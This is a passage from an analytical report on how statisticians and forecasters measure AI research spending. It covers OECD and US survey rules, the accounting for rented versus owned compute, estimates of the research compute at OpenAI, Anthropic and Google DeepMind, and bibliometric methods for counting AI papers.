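The reply is more convincing for the first run at a new scale than for a repeat at the same scale with newer data. The best evidence would be the laboratory's written predictions from before the run. If it accurately predicted the model's test results, the cost and the finishing date, little technical uncertainty was left. If engineers had to stop the run and change the method, the case for counting it as research is good. Few survey coordinators will look for such records, because the whole form is supposed to take less than three hours.

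Many companies will probably rely on whatever they prepared for the tax authority. The OECD points out that tax guidance can shape the records companies keep, and therefore what they report to statisticians. Chan and colleagues suggest that standardised tax definitions could make AI companies easier to compare. That would work best within one country. Australia, for instance, divides eligible work into "core" and "supporting" R&D, categories it created for its own tax incentive.

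Legal definitions can differ even more. The EU's AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research and development, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) proposes using the scale and purpose of the work to separate scientific from product-oriented R&D. Training a model to study its internal workings would tend to count as scientific under that test, while a final run for a commercial product would not. The Manual includes product-oriented R&D, so a laboratory could report its final run as R&D to a statistician and, without contradiction, tell a regulator that it was not scientific research.

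Novelty matters less to forecasters. The final training run uses research compute whether or not its methods are new, so anyone who wants to measure total compute has to add back whatever a company left out by applying the OECD's rules strictly.

### When model building becomes routine

In the draft, the OECD warns that automation may make the stages of machine learning routine, which could call into question whether whole projects, or large parts of them, still count as R&D. This is a particular problem for AI laboratories because the Manual's creativity test requires human input, and every R&D project needs a contribution from at least one researcher.

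Automation could therefore reduce a laboratory's measured R&D even as the laboratory does more research. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on research staff and $2 billion on computing for research. The next year it spends the same on staff and $5 billion on computing, including $4 billion on experiments that AI systems design and run. If a statistician classifies those experiments as routine, reported R&D falls from $3 billion to $2 billion, even though the laboratory spent two and a half times as much on computing.

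The same ruling would distort a measure that Chan and colleagues propose for tracking automation, which is computing costs as a percentage of all AI R&D spending. They expect the percentage to rise as AI systems take over work from people. In the example, it rises from 67% to 83% if the automated experiments count as R&D, but falls to 50% if they do not. Chan and colleagues reasonably call separating computing from labour costs "straightforward accounting", but the company still has to decide which computing was for research.

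Under the OECD's existing rules, work inside a research project does not have to be creative by itself, so automated experiments should still count if people set the questions and the project as a whole meets the five criteria. Developing a new method for a routine task also counts, which would include building the automated system. The rules give much less guidance on projects in which AI systems also choose the questions.

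Outside the frontier laboratories, the OECD expects overcounting instead. Some organisations build their own models to avoid depending on outside suppliers, even when they could buy an equivalent product. They may report the cost as R&D although nothing about the model is new. The OECD also warns that, as AI spreads, more companies could report routine software development as research. A national total for AI research could then keep growing because of ordinary companies while leaving out more of the automated work at the frontier.

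## Computing power in research accounts

Two laboratories can agree on which work is research and still report very different costs for the same computing, because one rents its chips and the other owns them. The Frascati Manual and the American BERD survey both treat rent as a current cost, but for owned chips the manual counts the purchase price and the survey counts only depreciation. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use chips that their parent companies own, so any comparison of the leading laboratories mixes the accounting for rented and owned chips.

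### Renting and buying

Suppose one laboratory rents $1 billion of computing for a year. Another buys $1 billion of chips and charges a fifth of the price as depreciation in each of five years. Both use the computing only for research. The table is in millions of dollars and leaves out the owner's electricity and upkeep.

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented: R&D under the Manual | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
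| Rented: R&D in the American survey | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Bought: R&D under the Manual | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Bought: R&D in the American survey | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Bought: capital expenditure in the American survey | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

In the first year, the laboratory that rents reports five times as much R&D to the American survey as the one that buys. Under the Manual, both report the same amount that year, but the owner then reports nothing for four years while its chips are still running experiments. Depreciation is a better measure of computing used because it covers the years in which the chips work, but it depends on the accountant's guess about how long they will last. Writing them off over four years instead of five raises the yearly charge from $200 million to $250 million, even though the chips are the same.

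A dollar of reported research also represents different amounts of computing depending on whether the chips are rented or owned. At $2 per chip-hour (one chip running for one hour), $1 billion rents 500 million chip-hours. If a chip costs $40,000 to buy and install, $1 billion buys 25,000 chips, which can run for 219 million hours a year. The American survey would show $2.00 of research for each rented hour and $0.91 for each owned hour. The owner's spending on electricity and technicians narrows the gap, but the rental price also includes the supplier's profit.

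The accounts are most misleading when a laboratory switches from renting computing power to owning it. If a laboratory that rents a cluster for $1 billion a year replaces it with an identical one that costs $2 billion to buy and $200 million a year to run, its R&D falls to $600 million in the American survey but rises to $2.2 billion under the Manual, even though its experiments are the same. Anthropic may soon provide a real example. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company plans to set up its own data centres.

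Reported computing costs can leave out hardware that a company owns, as already happens on a small scale with Z.ai. Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese companies, disclosed their R&D computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts these costs over twelve months at $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai. MiniMax rents all of its research computing, so its figure is complete. Z.ai also owns some hardware, but its figure covers only payments to outside suppliers.

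### The American figures for 2023

Companies that performed or funded R&D in the United States spent $910 billion on capital of all kinds in 2023, according to NCSES. Only $38 billion of that, or about 4%, went to research assets. The survey excludes this spending from R&D but includes depreciation, which came to $24.1 billion for research that companies paid for themselves and $2.5 billion for research that others paid for.

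Depreciation made up less than 4% of the $722 billion total for American business, so the choice between owning and renting hardly affects that figure. That choice matters far more for AI. In 2025, 55% of OpenAI's R&D costs were research payments to Microsoft, its main computing supplier, according to audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained (Zitron, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*).

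The information industry reported $7.8 billion of capital spending on research assets in 2023. That is surprisingly little, given that OpenAI alone rented about $5 billion of research computing in 2024. Companies that buy chips to share among search, cloud customers and experiments probably record most of them as general equipment. A cloud company that builds a data centre for a tenant also has no reason to call it a research asset, even if the tenant uses it only for research, so its cost belongs in the $910 billion but not in the $38 billion.

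Statisticians cannot separate computing from other R&D costs. On the U.S. Census Bureau's form, a company could enter rented servers under leased equipment, cloud services under other purchased services, and minor hardware under expensed equipment. Each of these lines also includes costs unrelated to computing.

In its 2025 draft on software, the OECD recommended that surveys list the types of capital asset separately, so that companies understand what to include and report only the research part. The American survey for 2024 instead dropped its detailed questions about assets that companies own or lease. The questions may return, because the agencies rotate some questions on and off the form.

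### Clusters that do both jobs

A laboratory can use the same chips to serve customers and to run experiments, and can move them between the two as demand changes. It then has to decide how much of the chips' cost to count as research.

The reported cost of the same research can depend on how a company divides the cost of chips that also serve customers. For example, a cluster of 100,000 chips might cost $2 billion a year. Customers need 70,000 chips during the busy half of the day and 30,000 during the quiet half, and researchers use the rest. Over the whole day each group uses half of the chip-hours, so one accountant puts research at $1 billion. Another argues that the company needed 70,000 chips for its customers in any case, charges 70% of the cost to serving them, and puts research at $600 million. The BERD form accepts revenue as a basis for dividing research costs among a company's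 lines of business, but using it here would assign no cost to research, because experiments earn no revenue.

Whether computing counts as research depends on its purpose. Running a finished model for a customer is a service, but running the same model to write code for researchers or to produce training data is research. Denain and Wu count making synthetic data as R&D for this reason. A survey that asked companies to divide their computing into "training" and "inference" would group a growing part of research with services to customers.

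Outsiders have the most trouble measuring computing power at laboratories inside large corporate groups. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that would match the computing power of a mixed fleet. It estimates that Google DeepMind was using 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.0 million to 2.5 million. The interval is wide because nobody outside Google knows how the company divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

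### How Epoch AI divided OpenAI's bill

OpenAI is easier to study because it owned hardly any chips in 2024, so its cloud bills covered nearly all its computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for R&D that year and $1.8 billion on serving customers. About $500 million of the R&D spending went to the final training runs of released models, which is the source of forecasters' 10% figure. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

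The totals come from reports in *The Information* and *The New York Times* on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. OpenAI put training at $3 billion, serving at $1.8 billion and research at $1 billion, but it spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so the full research cost for 2024 would be $2 billion. Epoch AI then added research to training because OpenAI has not explained how it distinguishes them.

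Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs separately. It included the models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and March 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. For GPT-4.5, the largest of these, it used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, among other evidence, to estimate that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. With 65,000 chips, 120 days and a price of $2, the run would have cost about $370 million.

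For the other models, Epoch AI started from the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Denain and Wu give the conversion:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For example, a training run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, takes about 23 million chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and a utilisation of 30%. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $46 million.

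The weakest part of the estimate is the guess that OpenAI spread its research computing costs over two years. If it spread them over three, the R&D computing bill was $6 billion and final runs took about 8% of it. If it did not spread them at all, the bill was $4 billion and the share was 12%. The audited accounts, which came out later, make a much longer period unlikely. OpenAI's total R&D cost was $7.81 billion in 2024, so a four-year spread, which implies $7 billion of computing, would leave less than $1 billion for staff and everything else.

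The investor documents also contained projections for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI found the totals plausible after checking them against OpenAI's revenue of $3.7 billion and its large reported losses. The $1.8 billion for serving presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot.

The conclusion that final runs took a small part of the R&D computing bill is more robust than any of the dollar figures. At the top of every range, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion and the other models, at 30% utilisation, roughly $600 million more. The total would still be well under half of the $5 billion bill. Denain and Wu found the same pattern at the two Chinese companies, where final runs took 23% of R&D computing costs at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai.

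These are shares of spending. Shares of chip operations would differ, because experiments waste more chip time as jobs fail or wait for each other. If final runs reach 35% of peak speed and experiments 20%, a final run that accounts for 10% of spending performs about 16% of the operations.

### OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024

Sources disagree about how OpenAI divided its computing spending in 2025. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for R&D computing, and Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts the cost of running models for customers at $8.4 billion, which would be a nearly even split. In its audited accounts, however, OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion of its payments to Microsoft as R&D and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue (the cost of supplying customers).

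| OpenAI | R&D computing | Serving customers | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Epoch AI's estimate | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| 2025, projection and Sacra's figure | $9 billion | $8.4 billion | 52% |
| 2025, payments to Microsoft | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 64% |

The payments to Microsoft are the only audited figures in the table, but they may include services other than computing, and they exclude payments to OpenAI's other suppliers. Sacra's $8.4 billion is more than the $7.5 billion OpenAI recorded as its entire cost of revenue. If both numbers are right, OpenAI must have recorded some of the cost of running models under another heading. It did record $527 million of its payments to Microsoft as sales and marketing, which may cover free use of ChatGPT.

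R&D computing costs roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025 on either set of figures, but the quantity of computing grew faster. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosures of data centre power that OpenAI's fleet grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. If research used 74% of the fleet in 2024 and half in 2025, research computing grew about 3.1-fold. If the 2025 share was 64%, it grew 3.9-fold. Spending grew more slowly partly because computing became cheaper.

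A forecaster can estimate the return to research by dividing the log growth of efficiency by the log growth of R&D computing. With efficiency tripling each year, the estimate would be about 1.9 if computing is measured by spending, which grew 1.8-fold, and just under 1 if it is measured by chips, which grew 3.1-fold.

For 2026, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing, according to Epoch AI, and Sacra cites a projection of $14.1 billion for running models. The difference, about $36 billion, would cover research and everything else. That would be a very large increase, but I would not put much weight on it, because the two figures come from different documents and neither measures actual spending.

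Anthropic's computing bill has grown even faster. It reached $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). The figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. Most of the money went on R&D, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went on serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). The bill for the third quarter alone was $9.9 billion. Sacra notes that $5 billion of this was for short-term capacity at higher prices, so part of the latest increase reflects higher prices rather than more computing.

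### Credits, shares and double counting

Some suppliers of computing also own shares in the laboratories they supply. Amazon committed another $25 billion of equity to Anthropic in April 2026 as part of a computing deal, according to the investment firm InterCapital. When a supplier invests cash and the laboratory spends it on the supplier's chips, the survey can treat the bill like any other, because the investment is only a source of funds.

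Cloud credits are harder to value. Suppose a cloud company gives a laboratory 250 million chip-hours in return for shares. This computing is worth $500 million at a list price of $2 an hour, but $300 million at a supplier's cost of $1.20 an hour. If there is no invoice, a survey coordinator may mistakenly record it as zero.

Even an ordinary invoice may not reflect a market price when the buyer and seller have other business together. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, as Cape Fear Advisors point out in *OpenAI, adding it up*, and OpenAI paid it $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of OpenAI's total costs. If a supplier gave a discount to a laboratory in which it holds shares, the laboratory's reported research spending would fall even if it used the same amount of computing power.

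Combining the accounts of several companies risks double counting. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX under two agreements that will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. SpaceX records the chips as capital expenditure, and Anthropic records the rent as a cost. *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) describes the two companies as increasingly "two sides of the same AI compute bill". Adding SpaceX's spending on chips to Anthropic's spending on computing would count the same cluster twice, as would crediting all of SpaceX's chips to its own AI laboratory and then adding Anthropic's.

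The chain can be longer. Google, for example, rents capacity from SpaceX and also rents computing to Anthropic. Counting each chip only where someone finally uses it avoids double counting. The Manual likewise counts research where it is performed, and Epoch AI follows the same principle by keeping separate data on who owns chips and who uses them.

Contracts for future computing power should be excluded from the count, because they don't represent research effort until the chips are running. Forlini puts Anthropic's planned computing spending at up to $567 billion, while Downing puts its chip contracts at $800 billion. Cape Fear Advisors classifies $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments as conditional or open to termination.

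### What a survey would have to ask

A survey could avoid most of these problems by asking for chip-hours as well as dollars. For each model of chip, a company would report:

- the hours it used for experiments, for final training runs, for running models on behalf of its own researchers, and for serving customers, with idle time as a separate item;
- how many of those hours were on chips it owned and how many on chips it rented, and from whom;
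- the country where the chips were;
- the hours it rented out to other companies.

The hours a company rents out should roughly match the hours its customers report renting, so statisticians can compare the two to find double counting. Compulsory government reports on large clusters, where they exist, could be another check. Reporting idle time separately would also stop companies from hiding whether they chose the $1 billion or the $600 million figure for a shared cluster, since everyone would report hours of actual use.

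Location matters because researchers and chips are often in different countries. Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco rents a data centre in Norway for its experiments. If it enters the rent as a foreign cost on the BERD form, the American domestic total excludes the money. Norway's survey probably won't count it either, because the company that runs the data centre does no research. A world total that adds the two countries' figures would then leave out all the spending on that data centre.

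Statisticians should ask companies for hours of use by chip model and convert them to a common unit themselves, because the results would not be comparable if each company did its own conversion. A newer chip may do several times as much work in an hour as an H100, and the ratio depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Denain and Wu use a peak speed about 50% higher for an AI model trained with less precise numbers.

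The question would be too burdensome for most of the 46,000 companies in the BERD sample, but only those with very large computing bills would need to answer it. These companies should already have much of the information. Cloud suppliers bill by use, the software that assigns jobs to chips can record who ran each job, and Anthropic has estimated for investors how much of its computing serves customers.

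Public figures for OpenAI allow a rough estimate of its research computing. Its average fleet size, taken from the start and end of 2025, is about 1.06 million H100-equivalents, which could run for 9.3 billion chip-hours in a year. Epoch AI states that $50 billion is roughly triple OpenAI's 2025 computing budget, which implies a budget of about $17 billion, or $1.80 per chip-hour. That is within the range of $1.50 to $3 that Epoch AI used for 2024, so the estimates from electrical power and from spending are consistent. Research would account for 4.7 billion of the 9.3 billion chip-hours if its share was 50%, or 5.9 billion if its share was 64%.

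## What company accounts show about listed groups and private laboratories

Companies publish their accounts much faster than governments publish surveys. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic filed its results for the three months to 30 September on 2 November 2026, 33 days after the quarter ended. The delay for the BERD tables is about 20 months. Accounts also cover a company's work in every country, and an outside auditor checks the annual figures. They could replace a survey if each company reported its frontier laboratory's research separately, but the large listed groups do not. Private laboratories publish accounts only when they have a reason to, such as selling shares to the public.

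### Research expense under American accounting rules

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the accounting rules for American companies, issued its rule on R&D in 1974. The rule defines research as a planned search for new knowledge that could lead to a new or much better product, service or process, and development as turning that knowledge into a plan or design. Companies must normally expense these costs when they incur them, and they must disclose the total for each year. The rule does not require them to disclose the technology, the country or the number of researchers.

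This definition sounds like the Frascati Manual's, but the two totals differ in what they include.

| | Research expense in US accounts | R&D performed under the Frascati Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The whole group, worldwide | One country |
| Research bought from others | Included | Excluded from the buyer's total |
| Research done for a paying customer | Excluded | Included |
| Equipment | Depreciation, or the full price if it has no other use | Full price in the year of purchase |
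| Novelty | A new or much improved product or process | Findings new to the industry |

If a government pays a laboratory $200 million to develop a model, the laboratory's accounts treat the cost as part of serving a customer, but the BERD survey would count it as research paid for by others.

Separate rules on software can also reduce the research total, because a company may have to record some of a software project's cost as an asset instead of an expense once the project is far enough along. Buying an unfinished research project without the business around it can increase the total, because the price can be counted immediately as research expense, even if the seller did the work years earlier.

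For financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, a newer FASB rule requires listed companies to split their main expense lines in a note, showing employee pay and depreciation separately. Annual reports for 2027 should therefore show how much of a group's research expense went on staff. The rule does not require a separate line for rented computing, so it will probably stay in a remainder with other purchases.

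### Amazon's single line for technology

Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of listed companies, once asked Amazon about the lack of a research figure in its accounts. Amazon declined to separate research from its other technology costs, saying that its teams research, build and maintain products at the same time. Its annual reports still combine these costs.

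Amazon reports its research spending within a line now called "technology and infrastructure", which came to $88.5 billion in 2024. The line covers the pay of people who develop new products and of those who maintain Amazon's online shops, as well as depreciation, rent and electricity for data centres that serve cloud customers. Amazon spent about as much on research as Meta if half of the line was research, but less than Microsoft if only a quarter was. Anyone who ranks companies by research spending has to leave Amazon out, count the whole line or guess how much of it was research.

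Amazon's argument reasonably describes how software companies work, and frontier laboratories could make it too. An engineer who makes a model cheaper to run may be helping customers and researchers with the same code. But the difficulty of separating R&D from other work is not a good reason to publish nothing. In its draft guidance on software, the OECD encourages companies to keep records that separate R&D from other work in the same project, and to make "reasonable and prudent judgements" when they report. Amazon has to make such a judgement for the compulsory BERD survey, so the Census Bureau may hold an estimate that Amazon has not given its shareholders.

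### The EU Scoreboard

The European Commission collects research expenses from company accounts in its yearly Industrial R&D Investment Scoreboard. *Tracking R&D Leadership* (Long, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, uses the Scoreboard's figures for 2024. They cover 2,000 companies that account for about 90% of the world's business R&D. In 2014 the Commission needed 2,500 companies to reach the same share, so research spending has become more concentrated.

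The Scoreboard treats a parent company and its subsidiaries as one investor and assigns all of their research to the country of the parent's headquarters. It counts research that companies fund themselves and leaves out contract work for customers. It also leaves out a group's share of research at companies the group partly owns but does not control. Microsoft's total therefore includes none of OpenAI's research, even though Microsoft has a large shareholding in OpenAI.

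In their annual reports for 2024, Alphabet reported research expense of $49.3 billion and Meta reported $43.9 billion. Microsoft reported $29.5 billion for its financial year ending in June 2024. The three total about $123 billion, roughly two-fifths of what Long reports for all 149 American software and computer services companies in the Scoreboard.

The total for those 149 companies is $302 billion, which by coincidence is also the BERD survey's figure for American software research in 2023. The Scoreboard figure covers everything that American software companies spend on research, including work abroad and work on hardware. The BERD figure covers software research inside the United States by companies in every industry, including carmakers and banks.

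Exchange rates can distort comparisons between editions because the Scoreboard reports figures in euros. If the euro falls 5% against the dollar, an American company's entry rises by about 5% even if its research budget in dollars has not changed.

For frontier AI, the Scoreboard's bigger weakness is that it depends on published accounts. American law does not require private companies to publish accounts, so a private laboratory can spend billions of dollars on research without publishing any figures for the Commission to collect.

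### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Alphabet's $49.3 billion of research spending covers search, advertising, phones, cloud services and driverless cars as well as frontier models. Meta's total also covers more than frontier AI. Its headset and smart glasses division had costs of about $20 billion in 2024, much of which was probably for research.

Alphabet publishes one figure that comes closer to Google DeepMind's costs. It divides profit among its businesses and reports the remainder under "Alphabet-level activities", which lost $10.5 billion in 2024. This line includes the development of general AI models, but also corporate overheads and some legal fines. AI research spending could still exceed this loss, because the line also includes gains on currency hedges, which can offset some of the cost, and Alphabet charges AI work for particular products to the businesses that sell them.

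An estimate based on computing power is much higher. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind was using 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At $1.80 per chip-hour, the price that OpenAI's 2025 figures imply, that fleet would cost about $25 billion a year to rent, with a range of $16 billion to $39 billion across Epoch AI's 90% interval. Alphabet designs and owns many of its chips, so its accounts should show a lower cost for the same computing. Still, nothing Alphabet has published rules out either $8 billion or $25 billion for the laboratory.

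Growth in frontier research is just as easy to miss in group accounts. If Google DeepMind spent $10 billion in one year and $20 billion in the next, while the rest of Alphabet's research spending stayed flat, the group total would rise by only 20%. A forecaster who used Alphabet's total would mistake a doubling of frontier research spending for ordinary corporate growth.

British company accounts are another source, because even a wholly owned British subsidiary generally has to file them. DeepMind Technologies, the laboratory's original company, does. However, its income comes from selling research services to other Alphabet companies, so Alphabet sets the price of the research. Its turnover rose from £266 million in 2019 to £826 million in 2020, which turned a large loss into a profit without any outside customers. The accounts also cover only part of the present laboratory, because in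 2023 Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a research group based mainly in California.

### How reliable the private laboratories' figures are

A prospectus is the strongest source on a private laboratory. A company must file one with the SEC before it sells shares to the public, its annual accounts must be audited, and investors can sue over false statements. The SEC does not vouch for the numbers, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The text can also change. Anthropic filed the first public version on 26 October 2026 and had filed *Amendment No. 3* by 17 November. The results for 2026 in these filings are unaudited.

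Audited accounts that a journalist obtains are the next most reliable source. They have been through the same kind of check as published accounts, but the company has not released them, so outsiders cannot compare the journalist's copy with an official one. Press reports of internal projections are less reliable, because the company may have written the projections to impress investors. Estimates by research groups can be no more reliable than the documents they are based on.

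Filings by a laboratory's suppliers can fill some gaps. According to Susan Hill, SpaceX's prospectus revealed that Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. But suppliers disclose what matters to their own investors. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that CoreWeave, a cloud company, announced a contract with Anthropic in a press release but did not mention it in any of its SEC filings. Press reports put that contract at $6.8 billion.

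### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic sorts its main expenses by what it bought, not by what the purchase was for. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, gives the main lines for the first half of 2026:

- computing and infrastructure, $8.95 billion;
- sales, marketing and partnerships, $3.17 billion;
- personnel, $3.15 billion.

Operating expenses came to about $17 billion, which leaves $1.7 billion for everything else.

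This layout is more useful than Amazon's because it separates computing from pay, but both lines mix research with other work. Most of Anthropic's computing goes to R&D, so its research spending in the half-year was at least $4.5 billion, which is half the computing bill and none of the pay. The upper limit is about $12.1 billion, which counts nearly all the computing and all the pay. Counting two-thirds of the computing and half the pay gives $7.5 billion. A prospectus can be more precise. MiniMax and Z.ai gave enough detail in theirs for Epoch AI to separate research computing, customer computing and pay.

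Headline profit and loss figures are a poor guide to research. Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, but $34 billion of that was an accounting charge, according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. In the first half of 2026 it lost $80.7 billion, about $72.4 billion of it from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. These losses grew mainly because investors valued the company more highly.

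Total operating expenses are better but can still mislead. Anthropic's rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The third-quarter figure includes $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity. A forecaster who used total expenses as a proxy for research would count that $2 billion as research effort.

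### A check on press reports

Anthropic's prospectus makes it possible to test earlier press estimates. In December 2025 *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's own "optimistic" projections for the year were revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation. Epoch AI added these to get total costs of $9.7 billion. The same report put spending on training at $4.1 billion, which Epoch AI took as the cost of research computing. The report also gave a gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving customers cost 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion.

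The revenue projection was very close to the actual figure. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on the prospectus, gives revenue of $4.585 billion for 2025. The computing estimate also fits the reported figures well. Epoch AI's two amounts total $6.8 billion for the year, and Anthropic later reported $4.38 billion for the first nine months. That would leave $2.4 billion for the last quarter, between the $2.0 billion of the previous quarter and the roughly $3.4 billion of the next.

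The estimate of total costs looks too low. Without the $34 billion accounting charge, Anthropic's loss for 2025 was about $8 billion, not $5.2 billion. Share-based pay, which companies often leave out of projections for investors, could explain much of the difference, and other financing charges could explain some of it. If the missing $2.8 billion was all pay for researchers, research spending could have been close to $10 billion. It was at least $4.1 billion, the amount spent on research computing alone.

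This one success does not show that press reports are reliable in general. The projections came out in the last month of the year they described, when Anthropic already knew most of the year's results. A projection made early in the year it covers deserves much less trust.

### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI has filed for a public offering too, but confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. American rules allow a company to send the SEC a draft privately and publish it shortly before selling shares. Parekh (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's S-1* in late October that OpenAI's offering was expected in 2027, so a public prospectus may be months away.

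For now, the audited accounts that Zitron obtained are the best source on OpenAI's research spending. They show a total for R&D, so OpenAI's figure is more precise than Anthropic's, although Anthropic's comes from a stronger kind of document. The $10.59 billion of research payments to Microsoft made up 55% of the 2025 total, so OpenAI's research expense was about $19 billion, roughly two and a half times that of 2024. The other $8.7 billion or so covered staff, other suppliers and everything else. The *Financial Times* also reported overall spending of $34 billion for 2025, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. That supports the accounts as a whole but not the share that OpenAI assigned to research.

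SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, so its AI division now belongs to a listed group and has the same problem as Google DeepMind. In October SpaceX reported its first profit as a listed company, which Parekh attributes to the AI business. That profit is a poor measure of research effort. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to rent chips. If SpaceX counts this rent as AI income, its AI business can become more profitable by renting out chips that its own researchers might have used.

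### Research spending by laboratory

The table gives the latest full-year figure available, and the first half of 2026 for Anthropic. A gap means that the laboratory's spending cannot be separated from the published totals, not that it is small.

| Laboratory | Period | Research spending | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | $19.1–19.4 billion | Audited accounts obtained by a journalist | Good |
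| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1–10 billion | Press reports, checked against the prospectus | Fair |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $4.5–12.1 billion | Prospectus, unaudited | Good for total costs, weak for the research share |
| Google DeepMind | 2024 | Gap | Alphabet's research expense was $49.3 billion | No usable figure |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 2024 | Gap | Meta's research expense was $43.9 billion | No usable figure |
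| AI division of SpaceX | 2025 | Gap | Group accounts | No usable figure |

The range for OpenAI is narrow because it reflects only the rounding of the 55% share. A different definition of research could move the total by billions of dollars.

OpenAI and Anthropic together spent between $23 billion and $29 billion on research in 2025, more than a third of the $65 billion that the BERD survey found for all AI research in the United States in 2023. The comparison is rough because the years differ and the laboratories' totals include work abroad, but it suggests that two companies can now visibly affect a national statistic.

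Growth in one company's spending is easier to measure than the level of spending across companies, as long as the company keeps the same accounting methods. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023. It also estimates that OpenAI's computing spending is growing about threefold a year. Neither growth rate requires deciding which computing was for research, but both will overstate the growth in research computing if serving customers takes a rising share of the spending.

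Prospectuses also contain information about the future, which the BERD survey collects only as companies' own forecasts. According to Sacra, Anthropic had contracted to pay $69.8 billion, mostly for computing, in the twelve months after September 2026. Its computing bill for the third quarter was equivalent to $39 billion a year. If Anthropic pays on schedule and uses the capacity as it pays for it, its computing costs will rise by more than three-quarters in a year even if it signs no new contracts.

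## Counting papers, authors and citations

Company accounts rarely show how many people worked on a model. Scientific papers name their authors and usually their authors' employers, so anyone can count these researchers without a company's cooperation. Measuring research by counting publications, authors and citations is called bibliometrics. It works well for published AI research, but frontier laboratories publish only part of theirs. According to Stanford HAI, companies wrote about 11% of the 2024 AI papers whose authors' employers are known, and built 92% of the notable models of 2025.

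### Choosing a database

A count starts with a database of publication records, which give each paper's title, year and authors, and often an abstract. The National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025) draws 47 million articles published between 2002 and 2023 from Scopus, a commercial database. Stanford HAI uses OpenAlex, a free catalogue. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) merges five sources, including OpenAlex and arXiv, an open repository where researchers post papers before peer review or instead of it. The merged dataset covers more than 280 million articles, according to the *Documentation* of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), CSET's public data project.

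The same paper often appears on arXiv, in conference proceedings and in a journal, so ETO's software combines records that match on details such as title, abstract and references. About half of the articles in the corpus have no abstract, so only the title shows what they are about.

### Deciding which papers are about AI

The method used to identify AI papers can change the count by a million. In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) ran four methods on the same 72.6 million publications from 2010 onwards. They also checked how many papers from leading AI conferences each method found, since a good method should find nearly all of them.

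| Method | AI papers found | Share with a Chinese affiliation | Leading conference papers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 2.5 million | 44% | 50% |
| Subject codes | 2.7 million | 41% | 44% |
| Trained classifier | 2.7 million | 38% | 81% |
| Citation clusters | 1.7 million | 35% | 76% |

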